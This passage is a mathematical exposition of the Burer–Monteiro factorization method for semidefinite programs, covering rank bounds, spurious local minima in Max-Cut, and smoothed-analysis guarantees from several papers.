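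The factored problem is not convex, since U and −U give the same X but their average gives X = 0. It also has a rotational symmetry, because UQ gives the same X as U for every orthogonal k × k matrix Q. At a point where U has rank k, this symmetry gives the Hessian k(k − 1)/2 zero eigenvalues, which do not count as degeneracy.

A small k might exclude every solution. Barvinok and Pataki proved that if there is a solution, there is one of rank r with r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m, so k need not exceed the largest such r. For Max-Cut with 100 nodes, this is 13. To prove the theorem, suppose that X = UUᵀ is optimal, that U has k columns and rank k, and that k(k + 1)/2 > m. A symmetric k × k matrix T has k(k + 1)/2 free entries, so some non-zero T satisfies the m equations ⟨Aᵢ, UTUᵀ⟩ = 0. The matrix U(I + tT)Uᵀ then meets all constraints for small t of either sign. Its cost is linear in t and cannot fall in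 either direction, so it is constant. Moving t away from 0 until I + tT has a zero eigenvalue therefore gives a solution of lower rank. We can repeat this until the rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m.

A local method on U can either stay on the set where the constraints hold or replace the constraints by a penalty. Bhojanapalli, Boumal and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed analysis for low-rank solutions to semidefinite programs in quadratic penalty form*, study the penalised loss

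L(U) = ⟨C, UUᵀ⟩ + μ Σᵢ (⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩ − bᵢ)²,

where μ is a large positive number and U is unrestricted.

### A spare column certifies optimality

A second-order point U of rank below k is globally optimal. We prove this first for the penalised loss, which has the form f(UUᵀ) with f convex. Let S be the matrix of first derivatives of f at X = UUᵀ. The gradient of the loss is 2SU, so SU = 0 at a critical point.

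Since U has rank below k, some unit vector z satisfies Uz = 0. After a rotation, this means that one column of U is zero. We put an arbitrary vector x, scaled by a small t, into this spare column. The cross terms vanish and

(U + txzᵀ)(U + txzᵀ)ᵀ = UUᵀ + t²xxᵀ,

so the loss changes by t²·xᵀSx plus terms of order t⁴. At a second-order point this change cannot be negative to order t², hence xᵀSx ≥ 0 for every x, which means S ⪰ 0. Now let Y ⪰ 0 be any competitor. Convexity gives

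f(Y) ≥ f(X) + ⟨S, Y⟩ − ⟨S, X⟩ ≥ f(X),

because ⟨S, Y⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨S, X⟩ = 0. So X is optimal among all positive semidefinite matrices, including those of higher rank.

With exact constraints the proof is nearly the same. If the matrices A₁U, …, AₘU are linearly independent, a critical point has multipliers yᵢ such that S = C − Σ yᵢAᵢ satisfies SU = 0. If a move D preserves the constraints to first order, the curvature along it is 2⟨S, DDᵀ⟩. Filling the spare column meets this condition because it changes X only at second order. As before, S ⪰ 0, so every feasible Y satisfies ⟨C, Y⟩ ≥ Σ yᵢbᵢ = ⟨C, X⟩.

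The same calculation gives a practical test, which *Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) uses. After a local method stops at a critical point U, we append a column of zeros and look for an x with xᵀSx < 0. If no such x exists, the solution is certified. Otherwise, x gives a descent direction in the larger problem. Repeating this can raise k as far as n + 1, at which point the factored form no longer saves anything. To keep k small, we need to know in advance that critical points will have a spare column.

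### Counting the costs that can go wrong

Suppose that some critical point U has rank k. In both forms of the problem, SU = 0, where S is C plus some combination of the constraint matrices. The k independent columns of U all lie in the kernel of S, so S has at least k zero eigenvalues. It follows that

C = S − (y₁A₁ + … + yₘAₘ)

for some numbers yᵢ and some symmetric S with a kernel of dimension at least k.

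Few matrices C have this form. A symmetric n × n matrix has n(n + 1)/2 free entries. To choose one with a k-dimensional kernel, we need k(n − k) numbers for the kernel and (n − k)(n − k + 1)/2 for the matrix on the complement, which add up to n(n + 1)/2 − k(k + 1)/2. Larger kernels leave even fewer. The yᵢ contribute at most m further dimensions, so the costs that allow a critical point of rank k form a set of dimension at most

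n(n + 1)/2 − k(k + 1)/2 + m.

If k(k + 1)/2 > m, this is less than the dimension of the space of costs, so the set has zero volume. For almost every C, every critical point then has a spare column, so every second-order point is globally optimal.

Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira proved this for exact constraints in *The non-convex Burer–Monteiro approach works on smooth semidefinite programs* (2016). Burer and Monteiro had already found the same threshold on k, but warned that flat faces of the feasible set "can harbor non-global local minima". The dimension count shows that this can happen only for a set of costs with zero volume. The theorem requires the feasible matrices X to form a bounded set and the matrices AᵢU to be linearly independent at every feasible U, so that the feasible U form a smooth surface. The original version assumed only a smooth surface. Boumal and colleagues corrected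 this in 2018, because without linear independence the usual formula for the directions along the surface can fail.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues need neither assumption for the penalised loss, but they solve a slightly different problem. For example, replacing the constraint x = 1 with a penalty and minimising x + μ(x − 1)² gives x = 1 − 1/(2μ) instead of 1, and constraint violations generally shrink only like 1/μ. The penalised loss may also have no minimum. Suppose C = 0 and the only constraint on a 2 × 2 matrix X is X₁₁ = 1. If the noise makes C₂₂ negative, the penalised loss goes to −∞ as X₂₂ grows. The theorem is still true then, but there is no second-order point for it to apply to.

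A fixed adjacency matrix with entries 0 and 1 could belong to the exceptional set, but if we add independent Gaussian noise G to C, the perturbed matrix lies outside that set with probability 1. The noise adds the term ⟨G, X⟩ to the cost. This term is linear in X, so it preserves convexity in X, and quadratic in U, so it preserves the rotational symmetry. A random term linear in U would preserve neither. It also matters which entries are perturbed, because in Max-Cut a random diagonal only adds a constant to the cost.

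For Max-Cut the perturbation bias is easy to bound. Every feasible X has trace n, so the true objective at the noisy problem's solution is at most 2n‖G‖ above the true optimum, where ‖G‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of G. If each entry of G has standard deviation σ, then ‖G‖ is at most 3σ√n with high probability. For n = 100 and σ = 10⁻⁶, the bias is then at most 0.006.

### A bad cost with four rows, and its repair

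Some costs do have to be excluded. Bhojanapalli and colleagues construct a penalised problem with C = 0 that has a suboptimal second-order point even for k = n − 1. For n = 4 it has k = 3 and m = 5, so k(k + 1)/2 = 6 exceeds m. Let t be the trace of the upper-left 3 × 3 block of X, v the vector of the three entries above X₄₄, and s = X₄₄. With μ = ½, the loss is

L = 2‖v‖² + (t + s − 5)² + (2t + s − 5)².

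The minimum is 0, at t = 0, v = 0 and s = 5, where X has rank 1. If the first three rows of U form the identity matrix and the last row is zero, then t = 3 and s = 0, so L = 4 + 1 = 5.

Suppose we replace the zero row by a short row u with squared length s. To first order in s, the last two squares change by −4s + 2s = −2s. But now v = u, so the first term adds 2s, which cancels this change. The curvature is therefore zero in the directions that change only the last row. The Hessian at this point has one eigenvalue of 120 and eleven zeros. Rotations account for three of the zeros, the last row for another three, and trace-preserving changes to the upper-left block for the remaining five.

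There is still a way down. Scaling the upper-left block of X by 1 + α while adding the last row gives

L = 5 + 45α² + 20αs + 2s².

At α = −2s/9 this equals 5 − 2s²/9, which is below 5. The point is a degenerate saddle, and the loss falls only with the fourth power of the length of the new row, so a row of length 0.3 lowers it by just 0.0018. If we halve the weight of the last two squares, the new row adds 2s to the loss and subtracts only s, so the point becomes a spurious local minimum with a loss of 2.5.

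Adding the cost C = τ·diag(1, −1, 0, 0) fixes both versions for any nonzero τ. At a critical point of rank 3, the matrix S would have a three-dimensional kernel and hence rank at most 1. But the constraint matrices contribute only a multiple pI of the identity to the upper-left block of S, so that block is diag(p + τ, p − τ, p). These three numbers are different, so at most one is zero and S has rank at least 2. Therefore no critical point has rank 3, and every second-order point is globally optimal.

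A small perturbation is enough because the bad point lies on a plateau when C = 0, where every X with t = 3, v = 0 and s = 0 has the same loss. The new cost adds τ(X₁₁ − X₂₂), which tilts the plateau. For positive τ, the downhill direction leads towards the matrix whose only non-zero entry is X₂₂ = 3. At that matrix, U needs only one non-zero column, so making its last row non-zero in another column keeps v = 0 and lowers the loss immediately. With τ = 0.0001, however, the gradient at the old bad point has norm only 0.00028, which an algorithm with a coarser tolerance would treat as zero.

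### Max-Cut with 100 nodes: rank 13 is enough, rank 12 is not

For Max-Cut with n = 100, the condition k(k + 1)/2 > m holds from k = 14 onwards. Waldspurger and Waters (2019), in *Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization*, relax it to

k(k + 1)/2 + k > m,

which lowers the rank to 13. They work with exact constraints, under essentially the same assumptions as Boumal and colleagues.

The extra k comes from using curvature as well as the gradient. Let U be a second-order point that is not optimal. It has rank k, and some x satisfies xᵀSx < 0. Consider moves D = xzᵀ + UR, where z is a vector with k entries and R is a symmetric k × k matrix. Because SU = 0, the curvature along D is 2‖z‖²·xᵀSx, which is negative unless z = 0. The constraints impose m linear equations on the k + k(k + 1)/2 unknowns in z and R. When there are more unknowns than equations, a non-zero solution exists,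 and it must have z = 0 because U has no direction of negative curvature. So D = UR, which has zero curvature and changes X, and therefore is not a rotation. Above the new threshold, every non-optimal second-order point is therefore degenerate, even excluding rotations.

Sard's theorem excludes such points for almost every C. If we count points that differ by a rotation as one, the pairs of a cost and one of its critical points of rank k form a set with the same dimension as the space of costs. The map that sends each pair to its cost has a singular derivative exactly where the critical point is degenerate. The costs that have a degenerate critical point of rank k therefore have measure zero, as do the bad tilts of a smooth function.

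The guarantee no longer holds at k = 12. For every k with k(k + 1)/2 + k ≤ n, Waldspurger and Waters find a set of costs with non-zero volume for which the factored Max-Cut problem has a spurious local minimum, even though the semidefinite program has a unique solution, of rank 1. They choose this solution and the point that will be the spurious minimum, then construct a cost for which that point is a non-degenerate local minimum, so nearby costs have a similar minimum.

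A ring of five nodes is an example with k = 2, where 3 + 2 = 5 just fails to exceed n. Let C have the entry −1 for neighbours on the ring and 0 elsewhere. The best arrangement makes all five unit vectors equal and costs −10. If we instead space them evenly around the circle, with neighbours 72° apart, the cost is −10·cos 72° ≈ −3.1. Turning the vectors by small angles δᵢ raises it by about

cos 72° · Σ (δᵢ₊₁ − δᵢ)²,

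which is positive unless all the angles are equal, and then the move is a rotation. This minimum is non-degenerate and survives every sufficiently small change of C. If an adversary picks this cost and we add Gaussian noise, the probability that the bad minimum remains tends to 1 as the noise shrinks. A third column does help, since all five vectors can then lean out of the plane to the same side, which lowers the cost immediately.

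The theorem does not establish how common such failures are, because it guarantees a small ball of bad costs but gives no bound on the ball's size. Multiplying C by a positive number or adding a diagonal matrix to it does not change the landscape, so the bad set is unbounded, but it may still occupy a tiny fraction of all directions. Waldspurger and Waters note that in many applications local methods succeed as soon as k is slightly larger than the rank of the solution.

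For some other programs the threshold is less sharp. If every feasible matrix has rank at least r, the proof of failure applies only when k(k + 1)/2 + kr ≤ m. In a program for aligning 100 rotations in three dimensions, m = 600 and r = 3. For this program, 34 columns suffice for almost every cost and failures occur with up to 31 columns, but neither theorem covers 32 or 33.

Justifying fewer columns requires using properties of the cost matrix C. In *synchronisation*, the task of recovering rotations or similar objects from noisy pairwise comparisons, researchers ask how much noise the landscape can have at a given rank and still be benign. *Improved Global Landscape Guarantees for Low-rank Factorization in Synchronization* (2026) notes that without noise it is simple to show there are no spurious minima. Wu (2026), in *Simple Cuts, Simple Landscape*, instead measures the structure of C by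 its rank-width, which is small if one can repeatedly split the nodes so that the block of C linking each part to the rest has low rank. For cost matrices of rank-width at most w, 2w columns make every "non-flat" second-order point optimal, regardless of n.

### Exceptional costs up to rank 50

From rank 13 upwards, a cost with a spurious minimum must be exceptional, but such costs might not exist. The dimension count cannot settle whether they exist, because it can also exclude harmless costs. *Deterministic guarantees for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of smooth semidefinite programs* (Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira, 2018) gives the example of minimising a quadratic function on a sphere. With k = 2, some costs give critical points without a spare column, yet every second-order point is optimal for every cost. The example with C = 0 does not settle the question for exact constraints either,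 because every feasible point is then optimal.

Boumal and colleagues did prove that Max-Cut has no exceptional costs for k > n/2. The moves D = xzᵀ + UR give a short proof. For Max-Cut, D has to satisfy one equation for each row uᵢ of U:

xᵢ(uᵢ·z) + uᵢᵀRuᵢ = 0.

If U has rank k, we can pick k linearly independent rows and, for any z, choose R to satisfy their equations. R can depend linearly on z, so the other n − k equations become linear equations in the k entries of z. If n − k < k, they have a non-zero solution and D has negative curvature, so no suboptimal second-order point can exist. For n = 100, this covers k ≥ 51.

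O'Carroll, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound*, showed that n/2 is the exact limit. For every k from 2 to n/2, they construct a cost with a spurious local minimum. Together, the results for Max-Cut with 100 nodes are:

| Columns k | Costs with a spurious local minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | a set of non-zero volume | Waldspurger and Waters |
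| 13 to 50 | some, but a set of zero volume | Waldspurger and Waters; O'Carroll and colleagues |
| 51 or more | none | Boumal and colleagues |

The construction is easiest to follow with four nodes and k = 2. Group the nodes into two pairs and let E₁ and E₂ be the sums of the unit vectors in each pair. O'Carroll and colleagues choose C so that the cost is

‖E₁‖² + ‖E₂‖² − 4E₁·E₂.

If all four vectors are equal, the cost is 4 + 4 − 16 = −8, the global minimum. At the bad point, the vectors in one pair point in opposite directions along the horizontal axis and those in the other pair point in opposite directions along the vertical axis, so E₁ = E₂ = 0 and the cost is 0.

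To see that this is a local minimum, suppose that the vectors of a pair are not quite opposite. Their sum is then a short vector perpendicular to the pair's axis. If p and q are the signed lengths of the two sums and θ is the angle between the axes, the cost is

p² + q² − 4pq·cos θ.

The eigenvalues of this quadratic form in p and q are 1 + 2cos θ and 1 − 2cos θ. Both are positive as long as the axes are more than 60° apart, so near θ = 90° no small move lowers the cost. But changing θ while p = q = 0 leaves the cost unchanged, so at the bad point the cost has a direction of zero curvature that does not come from rotating all the vectors together.

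A spurious minimum whose only zero curvatures come from rotation, like the one on the ring of five nodes, persists when C changes slightly, and its value stays above the optimum. Every cost matrix in a small ball around C then has a spurious minimum. A spurious minimum that exists only for a zero-volume set of cost matrices must therefore be degenerate, with another direction of zero curvature.

This made the general construction hard to verify, because neither the Hessian nor any higher derivative can prove that the point is a minimum. O'Carroll and colleagues place n/2 pairs on n/2 perpendicular axes. To prove that this point is a minimum, they consider gradient descent from an arbitrary nearby point. With small steps, the cost never rises, and the descent converges to an arrangement in which the members of each pair are opposite again. All these arrangements have the same cost as the bad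 point, so the nearby point cannot have a lower cost. For k < n/2 columns, they use the construction on 2k nodes and give the remaining nodes zero cost.

One of their families assigns the same cost to any two nodes from different pairs, so its rank-width is 1. Wu's theorem would then require only two columns, so this family's spurious minima must be among the flat points that the theorem does not cover.

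These minima can attract many nearby starting points. For a member of this family with n = 1000 and k = 500, O'Carroll and colleagues displaced every unit vector of the bad arrangement in a random direction and ran a standard second-order solver. With a displacement of about 0.26, all 50 runs ended at a spurious point, but with 0.28 only 3 did. The experiment measures the width of the basin around the bad point, not how often runs from a fully random arrangement would end there, which should be rare in so many dimensions.

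O'Carroll and colleagues cite a theorem by Mei and colleagues showing that, if all edge weights are non-negative, the value at every local minimum is within a relative error of order 1/k of the optimum. The matrix X may still be badly wrong, which matters in applications that need X itself. In the family used for the experiments, which has some negative weights, the bad X has rank n/2, while the true solution has rank 1.

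Noise in C removes these minima by tilting the valley. With two pairs of nodes, small noise G adds a constant plus 2g·cos θ to the cost along the valley floor, where g is a signed sum of the four noise entries that link the pairs. With probability 1, g is nonzero, so the axes turn. Whatever the sign of g, they turn until they are 60° apart, where one of the eigenvalues 1 ± 2cos θ reaches zero and a descent direction appears. But the slope of the valley is proportional to the noise, so tiny noise produces only a tiny gradient on the valley floor.

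## Semidefinite programs again: from probability 1 to a usable guarantee

In the example with two pairs of nodes, an algorithm can still stop in the valley of spurious minima after Gaussian noise has tilted it. Where the axes of the pairs are perpendicular, the slope along the valley floor is about 2|g|, where g is a signed sum of noise entries with standard deviation 2σ. An algorithm that accepts gradient norms up to ε can stop there whenever |g| ≤ ε/2. This happens with probability about 0.2ε/σ, or 2% for ε = σ/10. The objective value at such a point is about 8 above the minimum.

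Let C be any exceptional cost, and let U be a spurious second-order point of its penalised loss. Changing C by a matrix E changes the gradient at U by 2EU and each Hessian eigenvalue by at most 2‖E‖. For small ε, U is therefore still an approximate second-order point for every cost within ε/(2‖U‖_F) of C, where ‖U‖_F is the square root of the sum of U's squared entries. These costs form a ball of positive volume around C, even though the set of exceptional costs has zero volume. To show that approximate second-order points are nearly optimal for every cost, Boumal and colleagues needed k = n + 1 columns, which gives U more entries than X.

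With fewer columns, the best we can hope for is a statement in the style of Spielman and Teng: for any cost C, after adding noise of size σ, all approximate second-order points are nearly optimal with high probability, provided ε is small enough compared with σ. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved the first such theorem, for the penalised loss.

### Noise keeps eigenvalues away from zero

Let G be a symmetric matrix whose entries on and above the diagonal are independent Gaussians of standard deviation σ. With the cost C + G, the gradient of the penalised loss is 2(M + G)U, where

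M = C + 2μ Σᵢ rᵢAᵢ and rᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩ − bᵢ.

The *residual* rᵢ is the amount by which U violates constraint i. At an approximate critical point, ‖(M + G)U‖_F ≤ ε/2, so the product of the random matrix M + G and U is nearly zero.

The smallest singular value of U, written σ_k(U), is the smallest length of Uz over all unit vectors z. It is zero exactly when U has rank below k. Since U stretches every direction by at least σ_k(U),

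‖(M + G)U‖_F ≥ σ_k(U)·√(λ₁² + … + λ_k²),

where λ₁, …, λ_k are the k eigenvalues of M + G closest to zero. If these eigenvalues are not all tiny, σ_k(U) has to be small.

The eigenvalues of G alone spread over the interval from −2σ√n to 2σ√n. Near zero, neighbours are about πσ/√n apart, so the k-th closest to zero is at a distance of order kσ/√n. Adding a fixed matrix M could move some eigenvalues towards zero, but it is very unlikely to bring k of them there at once, because a k-dimensional kernel imposes k(k + 1)/2 conditions on a symmetric matrix. Using a theorem of Nguyen on random matrices, Bhojanapalli and colleagues show that for any fixed M

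P(λ₁² + … + λ_k² < k²σ²/(c₀n)) ≤ exp(k log n − 0.4k²),

where c₀ is a universal constant that they do not compute.

### Covering all possible residuals

This bound does not yet apply, because M is not fixed. It depends on the residuals at U, and U depends on the noise. If M could be any matrix, M = −G would cancel the noise. But M differs from C only by a combination of the m constraint matrices, so it has at most m degrees of freedom.

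Suppose that the vector r of residuals has length at most B, and let ‖A‖ be the norm of the map that sends X to the m numbers ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩. Then M lies within 2μB‖A‖ of C. We cover this region with a grid fine enough that every M is within kσ/(2√(c₀n)) of a grid point. About

(1 + 8μB‖A‖√(c₀n)/(kσ))^m

points are enough. The eigenvalue bound holds at all grid points simultaneously, except with a probability of at most the number of points times exp(k log n − 0.4k²). Moving from a grid point to M lowers the root of λ₁² + … + λ_k² by at most half its guaranteed size.

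For this to work, 0.4k² has to outweigh m times a logarithm. Bhojanapalli and colleagues find that

k ≥ 3[log(n/δ) + √(m log(1 + 8μB‖A‖√(c₀n)/σ))]

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, apart from the chance that some residuals exceed B, every approximate critical point then satisfies

σ_k(U) ≤ 2ε√(c₀n)/(σk).

This is a quantitative version of the dimension count, in which k(k + 1)/2 had to exceed m. The logarithm comes from the number of grid points.

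The argument needs the bound B, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove one in two situations. If C is positive definite and the noise is small enough that C + G has all its eigenvalues above some λ > 0, multiplying the gradient by U gives

λ‖U‖_F² + 2μ(‖r‖² − ‖r‖·‖b‖) ≤ ½ε‖U‖_F.

The middle term is at least −½μ‖b‖², so neither U nor r can be large. This covers matrix completion (filling in a table from some known entries), where C is the identity. The theorem makes no assumption about which entries are known. But with m known entries it requires k of order √m, and it does not guarantee a solution of lower rank even if one exists.

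If the feasible matrices X form a bounded set, C need not be positive definite. In that case, some positive definite matrix A₀ gives ⟨A₀, X⟩ the same value at every feasible X. In Max-Cut, A₀ = I works because the trace of X is always n. Adding this redundant constraint to the penalty makes the loss grow like ‖U‖_F⁴ in every direction, which outweighs any negative cost. For other programs there may be no bound, as in the 2 × 2 example where noise made the penalised loss unbounded below.

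### Near rank deficiency gives near optimality

An exact second-order point with a spare column is optimal, because we can put any vector x into that column. If σ_k(U) is small but not zero, the column is only nearly spare. Take a unit vector z with ‖Uz‖ = σ_k(U) and consider the move xzᵀ for a unit vector x. It changes the constraint values to first order by at most 2‖A‖σ_k(U), which adds at most 4μ‖A‖²σ_k(U)² to half the curvature. If every Hessian eigenvalue is at least −γ√ε, where γ is a constant, then S = M + G satisfies

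xᵀSx ≥ −½γ√ε − 4μ‖A‖²σ_k(U)².

When σ_k(U)² ≤ γ√ε/(8μ‖A‖²), no eigenvalue of S is below −γ√ε. By convexity, the loss at U then exceeds the minimum by at most

γ√ε·tr(X̃) + ½ε‖U‖_F,

where X̃ is a global minimiser of the penalised loss over all positive semidefinite matrices and tr is the trace.

Inserting the bound on σ_k(U) turns the condition into

ε^(3/2) ≤ γk²σ²/(32c₀nμ‖A‖²).

So ε must shrink like σ^(4/3). Cutting σ tenfold requires an ε about 22 times smaller. The step count of noisy gradient descent grows like 1/ε², so it then needs about 460 times as many steps.

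This theorem concerns the perturbed penalised loss. Bhojanapalli and colleagues do not show how well U satisfies the original constraints, or how close its objective value is to that of the original program.

### Exact constraints and phase retrieval

Pumir, Jelassi and Boumal (2018), in *Smoothed analysis of the low-rank approach for smooth semidefinite programs*, close this gap for programs whose constraints define a smooth surface and whose feasible matrices have trace at most R. The algorithm stays on the surface, so it satisfies the constraints exactly. Multipliers yᵢ take the place of the residuals, and S = C + G − Σ yᵢAᵢ. Because the feasible set is bounded, the sum Σ yᵢAᵢ has norm at most κ = RK(‖C‖ + 3σ√n), where K depends only on the constraints. The covering argument therefore needs no separate assumption. With

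k ≥ 3[log n + √log(1/δ) + √(m log(1 + 6κ√(c₀n)/σ))]

columns, Pumir and colleagues obtain the same bound on σ_k(U) as before, without the factor 2. The failure probability is at most δ + exp(−n/2).

Let ε_H be the tolerance on half the curvature. The cost of U in the perturbed program exceeds the optimum by at most

R(ε_H + K(2 + KR)²·‖C + G‖·σ_k(U)²) + ½ε√R.

For the original program, the perturbation bias adds at most 2R‖G‖ ≤ 6σ√n·R, by the same argument as for Max-Cut.

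Their main application is phase retrieval, which means recovering a complex signal from only the magnitudes of n measurements. The n missing phases are complex numbers of absolute value 1, so the relaxed problem resembles Max-Cut with complex unit vectors in place of real ones. It has R = n and K = 1. A complex Hermitian k × k matrix has k² free real parameters, so the dimension count requires k² > n instead of k(k + 1)/2 > n.

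### A trade-off with 10,000 nodes

For real Max-Cut with n = 10,000 and ‖C‖ = 1, the objective per node, ⟨C, X⟩/n, lies between −1 and 1, and the general factor K(2 + KR)² is about 10⁸. A direct calculation gives a much smaller factor. The part of the move xzᵀ that violates the constraints has rows xᵢ(uᵢ·z)uᵢ, whose squared lengths sum to at most σ_k(U)². Since ‖S‖ is at most (1 + √n)‖C + G‖, we can replace 10⁸ by 3(1 + √n), or about 300.

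The table below uses this factor with δ = 0.01 and c₀ = 1, because the value of c₀ is not known. The fourth column gives the largest gradient tolerance at which the incomplete rank deficiency adds at most 0.001 to the cost per node.

| Noise σ | Columns required | Bound on σ_k(U) for ε = 10⁻⁶ | Largest tolerance ε | Bound on the bias per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,470 | 0.00007 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
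| 10⁻⁴ | 1,530 | 0.0007 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,600 | 0.006 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.006 |

More noise brings U closer to rank deficiency and lets the algorithm stop earlier. But with σ = 10⁻³ the guarantee is nearly useless, since a bias of 0.6 is almost a third of the range of possible costs. With σ = 10⁻⁵ the bias is acceptable, but the algorithm has to reach a gradient about 80 times smaller, which can take several thousand times as many steps.

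The number of columns the theorem requires hardly depends on σ, but it is more than ten times the 141 that suffice for exact second-order points. The theorem gives nothing new for small problems. For n = 100 and σ = 10⁻³, it requires 139 columns, while 101 are enough without any noise.

### Tubes around the exceptional costs

The covering argument adds a logarithmic factor to the bound and requires more columns as σ shrinks. Cifuentes and Moitra (*Polynomial Time Guarantees for the Burer-Monteiro Method*, 2019) remove both problems by measuring the volume of the bad cost matrices directly.

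They also allow U to violate the constraints slightly. Their approximate points satisfy ‖SU‖_F ≤ ε, and the curvature is nearly non-negative along all unit moves that preserve the constraints to first order within some tolerance s. If σ_k(U) ≤ s/‖A‖, the moves xzᵀ all qualify, and U is nearly optimal. A misleading point must therefore have σ_k(U) > s/‖A‖. Since ‖SU‖_F ≤ ε, the matrix S then lies within

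δ = ε‖A‖/s

of a matrix with a k-dimensional kernel, where δ now stands for a distance. So C lies within δ of the exceptional set from the dimension count. The points within distance δ of a set form a *tube* around it.

The volume of a tube depends on the codimension c of the set, which is the number of dimensions it lacks. In three-dimensional space, the tube around a plane fills a fraction of order δ/σ of a ball of radius σ, and the tube around a line fills a fraction of order (δ/σ)². A curved set could wind through the ball many times, but a set defined by polynomials of low degree cannot. If the set lies in N-dimensional space and its polynomials have degree at most D, then a random point of the ball lies in the tube with probability at most

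4e(4NDδ/σ)^c,

as long as δ is small enough compared with σ.

The matrices with a k-dimensional kernel have codimension k(k + 1)/2, and the polynomials that define them have degree n − k + 1. Cifuentes and Moitra draw the noise uniformly from a ball of radius σ in the space of symmetric matrices, so σ here measures the whole noise matrix instead of one entry. After covering the possible multipliers with a grid, they get

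P(some approximate point misleads) ≤ 4e·δ^(k(k+1)/2 − m)·(3κ)^m·(4n³/σ)^(k(k+1)/2),

where κ is now a bound on the size of the multipliers times ‖A‖. The exponent of δ is exactly the surplus in the dimension count. As soon as k(k + 1)/2 exceeds m, the probability goes to 0 with δ, whatever the value of σ.

If the surplus is small, however, δ must be extremely small. For Max-Cut with n = 100, σ = 0.01 and κ = 2, a failure probability of 1% requires δ of about 10⁻¹⁹⁷ with 14 columns and about 10⁻¹⁷ with 20. To keep 1/δ polynomial in n and 1/σ, Cifuentes and Moitra therefore require k(k + 1)/2 to exceed (1 + η)m for some fixed η > 0, which means k of about √(2(1 + η)m).

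They combine this with an algorithm that finds such approximate points and obtain the first polynomial bound on the running time of the factored method. The number of function evaluations grows like (4n³/σ)^(6(1+1/η)). For the example with 20 columns, where η = 1, this is about 10¹⁰³, so the theorem proves that the running time is polynomial but does not give a realistic estimate of it. Still, the exponent does not grow with the number of variables, unlike the exponent in the bound for linear tilts of arbitrary smooth functions.

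The output also nearly solves the original program, whose optimality conditions it satisfies up to errors of order σ.

### Perturbing the constraints as well

The algorithm must start from a U that nearly satisfies the constraints. For Max-Cut, any n unit vectors work. But in general the constraints are quadratic equations in U, and solving quadratic equations is NP-hard.

Cifuentes and Moitra look for a starting point by minimising the sum of squared residuals, Σ rᵢ², which is again a non-convex function of U. At a critical point of rank k with non-zero residuals, the combination Σ rᵢAᵢ of the constraint matrices has a k-dimensional kernel. If k(k + 1)/2 > m, this is impossible for almost every choice of constraint matrices. Adding noise to the Aᵢ and bounding the volumes of tubes again gives a polynomial running time, provided the perturbed feasible set is non-empty and bounded. Earlier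 guarantees for this least-squares problem relied on the *restricted isometry property*, a much stronger condition under which the map from X to the numbers ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ nearly preserves the size of low-rank matrices.

The optimality theorem also assumes that the matrices AᵢU are linearly independent by a fixed margin at every nearly feasible U. This assumption holds for typical constraints, but the running time increases as the margin shrinks.

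| Work | Columns k | What is perturbed | Guarantee for approximate second-order points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boumal and colleagues | n + 1 | nothing | nearly optimal for every cost |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | order √m, times a root of log(1/σ) | cost | nearly optimal for the perturbed penalised loss |
| Pumir and colleagues | order √m, times a root of log(1/σ) | cost | nearly optimal for the perturbed program; extra loss of at most 6σ√n·R for the original |
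| Cifuentes and Moitra | about √(2(1 + η)m) | cost, and the constraints if there is no feasible start | polynomial time; original optimality conditions hold up to order σ |

Cifuentes and Moitra also tested the effect of noise. Out of 100 random programs with n = 50, m = 28 and k = 7, they picked one on which the factored method succeeded from only 52% of random starts. With noise of size 0.2 in the matrices, the success rate rose to 87%. This is only weak evidence that bad programs are isolated, because they had selected the program for its poor results and almost any change might have made it more typical. Their theorem also doesn't cover this experiment, since it requires k(k + 1)/2 to exceed m, and here both equal 28.

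### Solvers that add no noise

Pumir and colleagues added no noise to the cost matrix in their phase retrieval experiments. They ran the factored method with k = √n columns, rounded up, on problems with n up to 10,000. At n = 3,000 it was about 40 times faster than an interior-point method and gave nearly the same answers. For larger n the interior-point method ran out of memory. They see the perturbation as a way to explain why the method works so well even though pathological cost matrices exist, and they do not expect to meet such matrices in practice.

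That explanation assumes that cost matrices in practice resemble perturbed ones, which is as doubtful for sparse graphs as for sparse linear programs. Adding the noise on purpose would also require much more computation. For a graph with 10,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, it would raise the number of non-zero entries in C from 100,000 to 100 million, and multiplying C by U would take about a thousand times as long.

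The algorithms in the theorems also differ from those used in practice. Burer and Monteiro, and many solvers since, handle the constraints with an *augmented Lagrangian*, which combines a penalty with running estimates of the multipliers so that μ need not go to infinity. Cifuentes and Moitra used this method in their experiments but left open whether it runs in polynomial time. Earlier work had shown that it reaches an approximate second-order point of the augmented loss, but such a point need not be an approximate second-order point of the original problem. *New Understandings and Computation on Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming* (2025) still describes the theory as a statement about local minima under generic assumptions. The survey *Optimization Techniques in Quantum Information* (2025) likewise limits the polynomial running time to "generic but not arbitrary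 objectives".

Without noise, one can still check the result after the run by extending the test on S to approximate points. If the smallest eigenvalue of S at a feasible U is −λ, with λ ≥ 0, and the gradient has norm at most ε, the cost of U exceeds the optimum by at most λR + ½ε√R. This bound is the deterministic part of Pumir and colleagues' argument and holds for any cost and any k. *Suboptimality bounds for trace-bounded SDPs enable a faster and scalable low-rank SDP* (2024) builds a solver, SDPLR+, around bounds for programs with bounded trace. This kind of check can certify a good answer but does not guarantee in advance that the algorithm will find one.

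One can also replace the random perturbation with a condition on the cost. *Benign landscape for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of MaxCut-type semidefinite programs* (2024) treats Max-Cut programs solved by a single labelling of the nodes with 1 and −1. One forms a Laplacian matrix from C and this labelling, and this matrix has one zero eigenvalue. If its largest eigenvalue is less than k times its smallest non-zero one, every second-order point is optimal. The condition is sharp because, when n or k is even, some costs have a suboptimal second-order point and a ratio of exactly k between these two eigenvalues.

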